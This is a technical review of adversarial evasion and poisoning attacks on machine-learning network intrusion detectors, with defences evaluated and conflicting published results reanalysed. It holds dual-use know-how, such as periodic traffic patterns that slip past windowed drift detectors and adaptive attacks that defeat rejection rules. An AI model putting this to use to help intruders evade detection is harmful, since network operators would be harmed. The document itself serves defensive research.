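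A proposed defense divides the features between two classifiers. One makes the visible decisions, and the other stays hidden. An attacker who probes the system learns only which features matter to the visible classifier, so the altered samples often fail to fool the hidden one. A rise in disagreement between the two signals an attack. On a dataset of phishing websites, accuracy over the whole stream was 68.5% with MD3 and about 90% with the divided features, which also triggered retraining. With correct labels for every sample, accuracy was 93.8%. The comparison assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the hidden classifier's role and can't observe its output.

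*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) studies drift detectors that compare two windows of time. Suppose a detector compares the last hour of traffic with the hour before, and an attack runs for the first ten minutes of every hour. Each one-hour window contains ten minutes of attack traffic, wherever it starts, so the averages are always the same and the detector never detects that the traffic is changing.

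In simulations with windows of 100 samples, this kind of periodic change usually produced no p-value below 0.27, well above the level that would signal drift. A detector with a fixed reference window of 150 samples caught it every or nearly every time. Combining detectors with different windows therefore lets fewer patterns escape detection. When a real attack begins, the first attacked hour would also differ from the hour before it.

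Kuppa and Le-Khac studied attackers who corrupt the data that a drift detector learns from. On network traffic, several detectors that had performed well under natural drift degraded steeply when the attacker injected misleading samples. Their own method remained stable with up to 20% misleading samples. This attack is poisoning rather than evasion, but it matters whenever a defender retrains on recent traffic. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, examine both kinds of attack on malware drift detectors.

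The absence of a drift alarm is weak evidence that no attack is under way, and new software or a change in working hours can set off an alarm when there is no attack.

### When the cause of a drop matters

The right remedy depends on the cause of the loss. If most of the loss appears in the no-attack control, the operator should first check the recording equipment and the program that calculates the features. If random changes cause most of the loss, the detector probably relies on fragile features, and more varied training data may help. If the loss appears only under the optimised attack, the defence has to withstand an attacker who, unlike natural drift, can respond to a model update by computing a new attack.

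Moving the threshold may be enough to correct for some shifts. In Alalawi's experiment on NSL-KDD, the penalty for missing an attack was ten times the penalty for a false alarm. XGBoost's average penalty per flow was 1.65 at the threshold that would be best if its probabilities were well calibrated, and 0.13 after Alalawi tuned the threshold on labelled examples from the new traffic. Recalibrating the probabilities on the same examples also gave 0.13. But recalibration did not help with the unseen Fuzzers, whose recall fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

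Why a flow was missed doesn't matter when counting the attacks that got through. In the invented example, the detector misses 65% of the altered flows, and a missed flow can do the same harm whether the replay, the random part of the change or the optimisation pushed it below the threshold.

Separating the two effects matters when estimating how many attacks will get through on a real network, because a natural shift affects all malicious traffic while an evasion attack affects only the flows that someone alters. If the drop in recall from 0.96 to 0.90 in the no-attack control also occurs after deployment, and attackers disguise 10% of their flows, overall recall will be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.845, where 0.35 is the recall on disguised flows. Of the 11.5 points lost, 6 come from the natural shift and 5.5 from the attack.

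## Reading published results and explaining why they disagree

Published estimates of how well the same type of model withstands evasion can differ by more than 70 percentage points. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report that a random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% after the smallest change they tested. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a random forest still detected 99.3% of malicious flows, although the attack was designed for trees and had a nominal budget fifty times as large. Both results could be correct, because the experiments differ in almost everything except the type of model.

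### Early results

Studies already disagreed about the robustness of random forests in 2021, when Alatwi and Morisset reviewed 61 papers on adversarial machine learning in intrusion detection. In one of the earliest, Rigaki computed adversarial examples on a neural network and transferred them to other models, of which the random forest was the most resilient. Under JSMA, its accuracy fell by 18% (apparently percentage points), compared with 27% for a linear support vector machine. The forest's F1 and AUC fell by only 6%, a third of the drop in accuracy, so its apparent vulnerability to the same attack depends on the metric.

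Yang and others attacked a neural network on NSL-KDD in three ways. F1 fell by 70% under ZOO, by 62% under a generative attack, in which a network learns to produce evasive samples, and by 24% under Carlini-Wagner. The smallest drop is weak evidence that Carlini-Wagner is the least effective algorithm, because ZOO queried the target directly, whereas Yang's team computed the Carlini-Wagner examples on a substitute model and transferred them. The team placed no traffic constraints on the changes in any of the three attacks.

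Other early studies compared forests with different models. Pacheco and Sun found the forest the most robust of three models on both of their datasets. Aiken and Scott-Hayward, who disguised floods of connection requests, found k-nearest neighbours the most resilient, while the forest lost about as much as logistic regression and a support vector machine. When Wang and others used a version of FGSM adapted to network features, a single decision tree's accuracy fell to 0.25, while two neural networks kept accuracies of 0.68 and 0.73.

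Counting how often the forest came first would not settle the question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that Pacheco and Sun used different distance measures to limit their attacks, so the attacks may not have been equally large. Alatwi and Morisset found that 60% of the studies they reviewed assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, which few real intruders have.

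### Recent studies side by side

The same problems affect newer work. For example, two attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had very different success rates. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras gave the attacker only the detector's decision on each query. The attacker could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each, and any sample that broke a consistency rule counted as a failure. The highest success rate was 35.7%.

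In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker full access to a detector trained by reinforcement learning. Their attack adds the same precomputed change to every malicious flow, then recalculates the dependent features. At a budget of 0.09, the detector missed 72% of malicious flows. The two attackers differed in access, budget and the features they could change, so the gap between 35.7% and 72% can't be attributed to the newer algorithm.

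The choice of metric also matters. In the second experiment, accuracy was still 0.73 when the detector missed 72% of malicious flows. If it classified every benign flow correctly, malicious flows made up about 0.27 / 0.72 = 37.5% of the test set, and the benign majority kept accuracy high.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked XGBoost and two models that learn from labelled examples supplied with each query. For each target, they trained a neural network to imitate its output probabilities, computed the attack on that network and then tried it on the target. They also added random noise within the same budget, which few of the other studies did.

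The table compares these experiments with others from earlier sections. It gives one main result for each, usually for a tree-based model if the study tested one.

| Study | Dataset | Attacker's access | Samples altered | Metric | Result | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (timing features) | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Decisions on queries | Malicious | ASR | Up to 35.7% | Consistency rules |
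| Heydari and Nyarko | UNSW-NB15 | PGD, source model not specified | Whole test set | Accuracy | Forest 0.87 to 0.70, neural network 0.79 to 0.50 | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues (universal change) | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Full | Malicious | Miss rate, accuracy | 0.72 missed, accuracy 0.73 | Recalculated features, 150 runs |
| Raj and colleagues | ACI-IoT-2023 | Full for neural networks, transfer for forest | Whole test set | Accuracy, weighted F1 | Forest accuracy 0.9998 to 0.268 | Noise test without published figures |
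| Alatawi | NF-UQ-NIDS | Transfer | Malicious, mixed with unaltered | Recall, macro F1, ASR | Forest recall 0.97 to 0.65 | None reported |
| *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* | NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15 | Average benign flow | Malicious | Recall, F1, FPR | XGBoost recall 0.999 to 0.451 | Benign flows untouched, FPR constant |
| Nassiri and colleagues | N-BaIoT (also CIC-IDS2017) | Output probabilities | Samples classified correctly before | Share of predictions changed | XGBoost 64.7% at ε = 0.5 | Noise changed 26.1% |
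| *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | Forest's scores and split thresholds | Malicious | Recall at 1% FPR | Forest 1.000 to 0.993 at ε = 0.5 | Random signs, exact search |

### The same epsilon on different scales

Budgets of 0.01 and 0.5 can't be compared directly here because these studies measure them on different scales. Suppose flow durations range from 0 to 120 seconds, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and an attacker lengthens a one-millisecond port scan probe as far as the budget allows.

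| Study | Budget | New duration |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (timing features) | 20% of the original value | 1.2 ms |
| *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* | 0.5 on a standardised logarithmic scale | About 5 ms |
| Raj and colleagues | 0.01 standard deviations | 201 ms |
| Heydari and Nyarko | 1% of the feature's range | 1,201 ms |

The second row assumes that duration behaves like the median feature in that study, for which a budget of 0.5 means multiplying the value by about five. Raj and colleagues describe their budget as 1% of the normalised feature range, but they standardised the features, so 0.01 means a hundredth of a standard deviation. Although tiny for a long flow, that change is enormous for a short probe relative to its duration, so their smallest budget can allow a much larger change than the budget of 0.5 that counts as an extreme stress test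 in the other study.

A large attack budget can also reverse the order of models ranked by how much their scores drop. In Heydari and Nyarko's experiment, the forest lost 17 points of accuracy at a budget of 1% of each feature's range, and the neural network lost 29. At 5%, the forest lost 38 points and the network 31. Both models had fallen to an accuracy of about 0.48, so the forest lost more only because its baseline accuracy was higher.

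Raj and colleagues claim that the models with the best baseline degrade most under attack, which they call the "False Champion Problem". With PGD at a budget of 0.1, their three models ended at accuracies between 28.0% and 29.6%. Because these final accuracies are so similar, the size of each drop mostly reflects the model's baseline accuracy. Their result at a budget of 0.01 needs a different explanation, because the neural network they call a CNN kept 95.5% accuracy while the forest fell to 26.8%.

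### A forest that seems to answer "benign" every time

The composition of the test set offers a clue. Of its 246,283 samples, 66,299 are benign and the rest belong to eleven attack classes. A detector that called everything benign would have an accuracy of

66,299 / 246,283 ≈ 0.269

Its precision for the benign class would also be 0.269 and its recall would be 1, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.269 / 1.269 ≈ 0.424 for that class. The other classes would have an F1 of zero, so the weighted F1 would be 0.269 × 0.424 ≈ 0.114. The forest's published scores are close to these values at almost every budget.

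| Detector | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "benign" | 0.269 | 0.114 |
| Forest, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| Forest, FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.112 |
| Forest, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.266 | 0.112 |
| Forest, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.118 |
| Forest, PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.112 |
| Forest, PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.139 |

The most likely explanation is that the forest classified nearly every altered flow as benign, regardless of the budget. It would then have missed nearly all of the altered attacks, and the remaining 27% accuracy would come from benign flows. Other combinations of errors could produce the same two scores, though.

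The forest's weighted precision of 0.728 under FGSM at a budget of 0.01 doesn't fit perfectly constant output. If the forest gave the same answer for every input, its weighted precision would be about 0.07, counting classes it never predicts as zero. It may have occasionally predicted other classes, since a few correct predictions are enough to give an attack class high precision even if its recall stays close to zero.

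The results for individual categories are harder to explain because they seem to conflict with the paper's overall scores. Raj and colleagues write that at this budget every category except brute force fell below an F1 of 0.4 and that benign classification essentially failed. If the forest had labelled every flow benign, brute force would have an F1 of zero and benign traffic 0.42. If it had still recognised all 7,418 brute-force flows and labelled everything else benign, accuracy would be 0.299 and weighted F1 0.147, which is further from the published scores than labelling every flow benign would give.

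### What the experiment changed

Raj and colleagues attacked the whole test set, including the benign flows. They also scored twelve classes separately, so a port scan that the model mistakes for another kind of scan counts as an error even though it would still raise an alarm. These choices particularly affect the neural networks' results. At a budget of 0.1, FGSM reduced their F1 for benign traffic to about 0.2, so part of their lost accuracy probably comes from false alarms on altered benign flows.

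A random forest has no gradient, so the team used the CNN to compute the changes and then tested the forest on the same altered flows. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, the CNN classified 95.5% of these flows correctly and the forest only 26.8%. The changes barely affected the CNN, so a weakness shared by both models can't explain most of the forest's drop in accuracy.

The name "CNN" is also misleading, because the network has six fully connected layers and no convolutions. The comparison is between a forest and an ordinary feed-forward network, so it provides little evidence about convolutional detectors in general.

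The forest's 30 features also included the flow ID, both ports and the timestamp, which can act as shortcuts. A flow ID usually combines the addresses, ports and protocol of a connection. The team converted each flow ID into a number, and common software assigns such numbers in alphabetical order. If the team's software did this, connections from the same machine would have neighbouring numbers, and a tree could isolate an attacking machine with two splits.

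Even a small perturbation budget could break that shortcut. The dataset has about 1.23 million flows. If nearly every flow had its own ID, the numbers assigned to those IDs would have a standard deviation of about 355,000, so a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow about 3,550 places along the list, possibly into another machine's range. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, the same budget would move a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly outside the attack period. Someone running a port scan can choose when to start it but can't directly edit the numbers that a researcher's software assigns to flow IDs.

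Raj and colleagues describe a test that could have helped explain the collapse. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 to the same features. The paper concludes that the CNN handled such shifts best but gives no scores for the test, so readers can't tell whether random noise would also have brought the forest down to 27%.

### The case for brittle splits

Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to how trees make decisions. Each split compares one feature with a threshold, so an arbitrarily small change can send a flow down a different branch if the feature's value is close to the threshold. A neural network's output changes more smoothly, and they argue that crossing its decision boundary takes a larger change. On this view, the forest's scores stay flat at larger budgets because the smallest change already crosses the important thresholds.

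The scale of the features makes this explanation more plausible. A tree can place a threshold between probes of one millisecond and ordinary connections of 200 milliseconds, even though the two are only 0.01 standard deviations apart in the example above. A neural network that receives standardised values may hardly distinguish them and rely on other features. The forest's ability to separate them precisely on clean data would then make it more vulnerable to this kind of change.

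Nassiri and colleagues provide independent evidence that tree-based models can be vulnerable. On N-BaIoT, a collection of botnet traffic from smart devices, their attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's predictions at a budget of 0.5, while random noise changed 26.1%. The gap was largest at a budget of 0.1, where it reached 52 percentage points. The optimised direction clearly mattered, but noise alone also had a substantial effect. Both results are compatible with the trees having splits that are easy to cross.

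Threshold splits can't be the whole explanation, however, because tree-based models all use them and still differ widely. After the earlier correction for unaltered flows, Alatawi's results give a recall on altered flows of about 0.29 for the random forest, 0.48 for XGBoost and 0.75 for LightGBM, even though all three received flows altered to fool the same neural network. Part of the difference may come from the alarm threshold, since the published scores imply that LightGBM flagged about 6% of benign flows and the random forest only about 1%.

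The attack also changed the benign flows in Raj and colleagues' test set, by the same budget as the malicious ones and in directions meant to make the CNN misclassify them. If small changes readily pushed flows across the forest's thresholds in every direction, many benign flows should have been classified as attacks. The overall scores suggest that nearly all of them were still classified as benign. The forest may have learned narrow regions for each attack and classified everything outside them as benign, which is a more specific weakness than general brittleness.

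A processing error could also cause this pattern. For example, a forest trained on unscaled values and then tested on standardised ones might produce the same prediction for almost every flow at any budget. Nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake, but its published results don't rule one out.

### Why another forest hardly changed

When a forest loses almost no recall, the first thing to suspect is a weak attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* used a black-box search that changed one feature at a time and kept each change that lowered the forest's score. This search tried only the largest allowed step up or down, so it could jump over a useful threshold. A second search therefore took the thresholds from the trees and tried values just above and below them. At a budget of 0.5, recall was 99.8% under the first search and 99.3% under the second.

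Searching one feature at a time could miss an evasion that needs several simultaneous changes, so the paper also formulates evasion as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that can represent every branch of every tree exactly. This exact search confirmed that the tree-based models were robust within the allowed changes. The main remaining possible reasons for the difference from Raj and colleagues' result are the limits on the attacker, the training data and the alarm threshold.

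The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, including forward packet sizes and timing. The victim's responses, TCP flags and initial window sizes stayed fixed. These limits are mostly realistic, but the model may also be able to rely on the fixed features as a shortcut. *A Three-Axis Stress Test* removed window sizes and server flags because they might identify the testbed rather than the attack, and its XGBoost model lost more than half of its recall. Its dataset and attack also differed, so this only suggests that such features could have protected the forest.

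The alarm threshold, which the study set for a 1% FPR, may matter just as much. A forest that separates the classes almost perfectly gives most benign flows a score near zero, so this threshold could be far below 0.5. If it is 0.1, a malicious flow still raises an alarm after an attack lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.30. Raj and colleagues' forest instead chose the class with the most votes, so it would let through a flow with 70% of the votes for "benign".

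Results for XGBoost show a similar disagreement on two versions of the same dataset. In Nassiri and colleagues' experiment on CIC-IDS2017, the attack changed at least 38.5% of XGBoost's predictions at a budget of 0.3. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, XGBoost still detected 99.2% of malicious flows at a budget of 0.5. Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change all 75 features, trained on 2,000 samples rather than the other study's roughly 121,000, and removed seven features that could almost separate the classes on their own. Any of these choices could make XGBoost easier to fool, so the difference can't be attributed to the attack algorithm alone.

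### Experiments that would settle the disagreement

Raj and colleagues saved their confusion matrices, so checking for constant output requires no new experiment. The matrix for the forest at a budget of 0.01 would show how many of the 179,984 malicious flows the forest classified as benign. Finding out why would take two further tests, whose expected results differ under the three explanations.

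| Explanation | Unaltered flows sent through the attack code with ε = 0 | Forest retrained without flow IDs, ports and timestamps, then attacked at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle splits in traffic features | Accuracy stays near 99.98% | Accuracy still collapses |
| Dependence on identifiers and time | Accuracy stays near 99.98% | Most of the accuracy remains |
| Processing error | Accuracy is already near 27% | Accuracy still collapses unless the error is fixed |

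The second test has to retrain the forest without the identifiers. If the evaluator only protected them from the attack, the forest could keep using them to recognise malicious flows, and its other features would look more robust than they are. The retrained forest also needs a new clean baseline.

If the retrained forest's performance still collapses, a random-sign control would show whether the direction computed on the CNN matters. It would be surprising if it did, since the same direction hardly affected the CNN itself.

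For a direct comparison with the more robust forest, the evaluator should then alter only malicious flows, limit changes on the logarithmic scale and use the search designed for trees. Recall should be measured twice, once with a majority vote and once with a threshold set for a 1% FPR. If the forest misses most altered flows under the majority vote but catches them at the other threshold, the choice of threshold explains much of the disagreement. If it misses them at both, the remaining possible causes are the datasets, the features and how each forest was trained.

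## Testing whether a defence restores the metrics

The easiest way to raise recall on altered flows is to lower the alarm threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. A defence has therefore restored some of the lost detection ability only if recall under attack rises at the same false positive rate (FPR). Many defence studies don't report the FPR, although readers can sometimes work it out from the other scores.

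### What each defence should change

Adversarial training adds altered malicious flows to the training data, with their correct label. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* gives the usual objective, written here with J for the loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner step searches for the change δ that raises the loss most within the budget ε, usually with PGD. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower that loss. Training alternates between the two, so the attack is recomputed as the model changes.

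In the earlier logistic regression example, FGSM lowered the malicious probability from 0.82 to 0.38 by making small changes to 80 features, each with a weight of 0.5. If the detector could reach the same clean score using ten features with weights of 1, the same attack would lower the weighted sum by 0.5 instead of 2, and the probability would fall only to 0.73. Adversarial training favours weights like these, but ignoring the other 70 features may reduce clean recall.

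An ensemble combines several models by voting, by averaging their scores or by training another model on their outputs. Combining models helps if they miss different flows. If nine models make independent errors and each misses 30% of altered flows, a majority vote misses only 10%. But if each model misses 85%, the vote misses more than 99%.

A detector with a rejection option can decline to classify a flow. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), the classifier answers if a certainty score M(x) is at least a threshold t and returns "don't know" otherwise. Studies often count every rejected adversarial sample as a success, so a detector that rejected everything would have perfect accuracy under attack. *FADER* (2020) points out that subtracting the rejection rate from this accuracy gives the share of samples assigned to the true class.

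Flows that a defence rejects should count as alarms, because someone has to examine them. If the classifier has an FPR of 0.1% and the defence rejects another 1% of benign flows, analysts receive about eleven times as many false alarms as the classifier alone would produce.

Regular retraining updates the model with recent traffic. It mainly addresses natural drift, but it can also make an attack computed against the old model less effective.

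| Defence | Recall on altered flows | FPR | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Should rise for changes like those in training | May rise if altered flows resemble benign ones | Should rise under attack, may fall slightly on clean traffic |
| Ensemble | Should rise if the models miss different flows | Depends on the voting rule | Should rise if the models make different ranking errors |
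| Rejection | Should rise if rejections count as alarms | Cannot fall unless the main threshold changes | Requires one score that combines both decisions |
| Retraining | Should rise against attacks on the old model | Should recover after benign traffic changes | Should recover on new traffic |

Adversarial training can fail to restore most of the performance lost to an attack. In the experiment from the paper that supplies the objective above, white-box PGD reduced an undefended network's F1 to 0.08. Standard adversarial training raised it to 0.28 and the paper's own method raised it to 0.33, while F1 on clean data stayed at about 0.95. Accuracy under PGD was also 0.33 with the paper's method, whereas always predicting the more common of the two classes would have scored at least 0.5.

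The new method penalises changes in each layer's output under attack, and training adjusts the weights of these penalties. The weights fell from 1 to about −19, which turned the penalties into rewards for larger changes. The improvement over standard adversarial training therefore probably came from other parts of the method.

### Alatawi's three defences

Alatawi's September 2026 study used a simpler form of adversarial training. Alatawi computed altered flows against one neural network and added them to the training data of all fifteen models, instead of recomputing the attack for each model as it trained. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 0.56 to 0.25. An adversarially trained ensemble of LightGBM models lowered it to 0.03.

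Three ensembles without adversarial training had attack success rates (ASRs) of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60, close to the average for single models. Their results varied greatly between attacks, as expected from the voting example.

| Defence | Average ASR | PGD | FGSM | C&W, L∞ version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles without adversarial training | 0.52–0.60 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained models | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
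| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final average attack success rate of 0.03 comes entirely from ZOO, which still succeeded 27% of the time, down from 44% with adversarial training alone. The other seven attacks had a success rate of zero. An attacker who could choose among the eight would use ZOO, so 0.27 is more useful to a defender than the average.

The fall in attack success rate (ASR) from 0.56 to 0.03 also overstates the defence's effect, because it compares the average of fifteen models with an ensemble built from the best one. Undefended, LightGBM had a recall of about 0.75 on altered flows, an ASR of 0.25. After adversarial training, its Robustness Index was 0.95, so its ASR was at most about 0.17, even if the index's other components were perfect. Starting from LightGBM, the defences therefore lowered ASR from about 0.25 to 0.03, which is still a large improvement.

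The ensemble's improvement doesn't seem to have come from extra false alarms. Alatawi gives no FPR for the ensemble, but its macro F1 of 0.98 requires an FPR below about 3%, compared with about 6% for undefended LightGBM.

### Why the same eight attacks are a weak test

The training and test sets contained output from the same eight algorithms, run with the same settings against the same neural network. Alatawi also gave altered flows their own class, "adversarial", beside "normal" and "attack", which encourages the model to learn how the algorithms change a flow's feature values. These changes were distinctive enough for the attack-type classifier to tell the algorithms' output apart almost perfectly.

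Some of those traces may be impossible in real traffic. If an algorithm changes a packet count from 3 to 3.4, a tree can use the fraction to label the flow "adversarial". An attacker who pads or delays real packets leaves no fractional packet count, so the ensemble would have to detect the flow some other way.

Alatawi altered only malicious flows, so the model could also learn to treat any trace of the processing as a sign of an attack. Applying random changes and the same processing to benign flows would test this. If the ensemble classified many of them as "adversarial", its low attack success rate (ASR) would partly reflect its ability to recognise the attack software.

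Leaving one attack algorithm out of training at a time would test whether the defence extends to new attacks. Closely related algorithms should be left out together, because training on PGD exposes the model to examples very similar to those from FGSM. The attacks should also target the finished ensemble. Alatawi appropriately limits the claim of robustness to the evaluated attacks and transfer setting.

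### A second layer and many false alarms

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, March 2026) presents a defence that combines three of these ideas. Seven classifiers pass their predictions to a logistic regression model. If that model classifies a flow as benign, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic tries to reconstruct it and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The team also trained the classifiers on flows altered by FGSM and by a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

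The table compares their F1, in percent, with that of k-nearest neighbours, which had no adversarial training.

| Dataset | Model | Unaltered | GAN | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Multi-layer defence | 84.23 | 77.24 | 89.22 |
| NSL-KDD | k-nearest neighbours | 77.05 | 76.30 | 83.58 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Multi-layer defence | 73.62 | 79.84 | 78.14 |
| UNSW-NB15 | k-nearest neighbours | 81.47 | 81.99 | 83.01 |

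On UNSW-NB15, the undefended model outperformed the defended one in every condition. On NSL-KDD, the defended system's F1 rose by five points under FGSM, but k-nearest neighbours gained 6.5 points without a defence. The altered test set may have been easier or contained a different mix of traffic.

Soltani and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributed to the detection rate on malicious flows. On NSL-KDD, the rate was 72.42% for the classifiers alone, 77.80% with the autoencoder, 90.29% with adversarial training and 92.99% with both. On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers alone detected 86.05% of malicious flows and the full system detected 99.97%.

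The published scores omit FPR but are enough to estimate it. Recall on unaltered data is 73.95%, apparently the average of the two classes. If recall was 99.97% for malicious records, it must have been about 47.9% for benign ones, which gives an FPR of 52%. With the 37,000 benign and 45,332 malicious records in the official UNSW-NB15 test set, these recalls also reproduce the published precision of 85.04% and F1 of 73.62%.

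The system therefore detected nearly every attack while raising false alarms on about half of benign traffic. On NSL-KDD, similar arithmetic gives an FPR of roughly 25%. Without the FPR of the version that lacks adversarial training, readers cannot tell how much of the increase in detection rate a lower threshold would have achieved.

The autoencoder raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the 95th percentile of errors on a validation set. If that set contained only benign flows, this rule alone would flag about 5% of the benign flows that reach the autoencoder. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the autoencoder may then detect few attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, an autoencoder had an average AUC-ROC of 0.90 but detected only 4.6% of malicious flows at an FPR of 1%.

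### When one generator supplies both training and test data

In July 2026, Basuki and Kurniasih used the same GAN generator on CIC-IDS2017 to produce extra training samples for three rare attack classes and then to produce the adversarial test samples. Their main detector was a TabTransformer, a neural network that processes each feature in the context of the others.

The extra samples raised its clean macro F1 from 82.96% to 86.50%, mostly because F1 for web attacks rose from 0.29 to 0.61. The next table gives F1 before and after adversarial samples replaced the real ones. The attacked scores are calculated from the published performance drop rates (PDRs), which are the relative falls in F1.

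| Class | No extra samples: clean | No extra samples: attacked | GAN samples: clean | GAN samples: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.52 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Web attack | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Infiltration | 0.86 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Every model trained without the extra samples had a PDR of 100%. When trained with them, the TabTransformer had a negative PDR for all three classes, ranging from −3.80% to −24.75%. A negative PDR means the model recognised the generated samples better than real attacks. It had trained on thousands of samples from the same generator that produced the test samples, so the test mostly measured whether it could recognise more of that generator's output.

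The generator had only 29 real infiltration samples to train on and failed to reproduce infiltration traffic accurately. Its output was more than nine times as far from the real data as it was for botnet traffic. The detector still scored higher on the generated samples than on real infiltration because it had learned to recognise the generator's mistakes.

Basuki and Kurniasih also trained a version that used random noise instead of GAN output to produce the extra infiltration samples. Its PDR for infiltration was 100%, while the PDRs for the other two classes remained negative. This was in effect a test on an unseen generator, and the defence failed it. The 100% drops don't necessarily mean that samples passed as benign, because F1 for an attack class also falls to zero if the model assigns all of its samples to another attack class.

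The extra samples barely changed a decision tree's macro F1 on clean data (95.91% to 95.79%), but they raised its false alarm rate on benign flows with small random changes from 10–12% to 37–49%. The TabTransformer's false alarm rate stayed below 3%. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend repeating the attack with an independent generator or a standard method such as PGD, which would be a much better test of the defence.

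### Does retraining alone help?

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first released in 2023, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested whether regular retraining without adversarial samples weakens evasion attacks. They divided CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by day and retrained three detectors daily on a random sample of all traffic so far. Keeping older traffic helps prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier.

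The attacker computed gradients on one day's model and used them against that model and the versions from the next two days. FGSM had these effects:

| Detector | Measure | Before attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.677 | 0.934 | 0.966 |
| | Recall | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| | FPR | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Convolutional network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
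| | Recall | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| | FPR | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Support vector machine | F1 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| | Recall | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | FPR | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that half of the test flows were malicious. The neural network's final recall is also recalculated, because the published value of 0.896 conflicts with the network's accuracy and F1.

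elShehaby and Matrawy altered the entire test set, so F1 mixes two effects. The attack hid about half of the malicious flows from the neural network, and retraining brought most of that recall back. The convolutional network kept almost all of its recall throughout. Its F1 fell because altered benign flows raised false alarms, and retraining reduced those.

The improvement did not always continue. Under PGD, the neural network's F1 rose from 0.666 on the first day to 0.943 on the second, then fell to 0.924 on the third.

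The support vector machine's complete recovery is surprising. Training a linear model like this one on overlapping data would normally produce similar weights, so the previous day's attack should still have had some effect. New types of attack in the later traffic may have changed the weights substantially.

The experiment did not recompute the attack against each retrained model. If an attack using the retrained model's gradients lowered the neural network's F1 to 0.68 again, retraining would only have made the attacker's information out of date. If F1 stayed high, the larger and more varied training set would have made the model more robust. The difference matters because an attacker who can obtain one day's model may be able to obtain the next day's. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, such as random padding, which don't use gradients.

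Later work has identified risks in the updates themselves. Zha and colleagues warn that a poor update can erase learned attack patterns and let known attacks through. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that deteriorated as it retrained on its own unverified labels. An intrusion detector retrained this way would add successful evasions to its training data as benign traffic.

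*Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (2024) combines retraining with adversarial training. It adds newly detected adversarial samples to the training data, but samples that evade detection are left out unless someone finds them another way. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) extends the tests to five models that learn continuously from a stream of traffic.

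### Attacking the defence itself

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified and limited only by the threat model. The attacker may not have the model's parameters, but in a transfer setting could, for instance, train a substitute that includes the same kind of defence.

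For a detector with a rejection rule, the attacker has to lower two scores together:

minimise s(x + δ) + λ · r(x + δ)

Here s is the malicious score, r is the rejection score, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding rejection. The attack succeeds only if both scores are below their thresholds. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that rejection rules can look effective against attacks on the classifier alone but fail when the attack objective also includes the rejection score. Against Alatawi's three-class ensemble, the corresponding attack would raise the probability of "normal", because lowering only the probability of "attack" might push the flow into the "adversarial" class.

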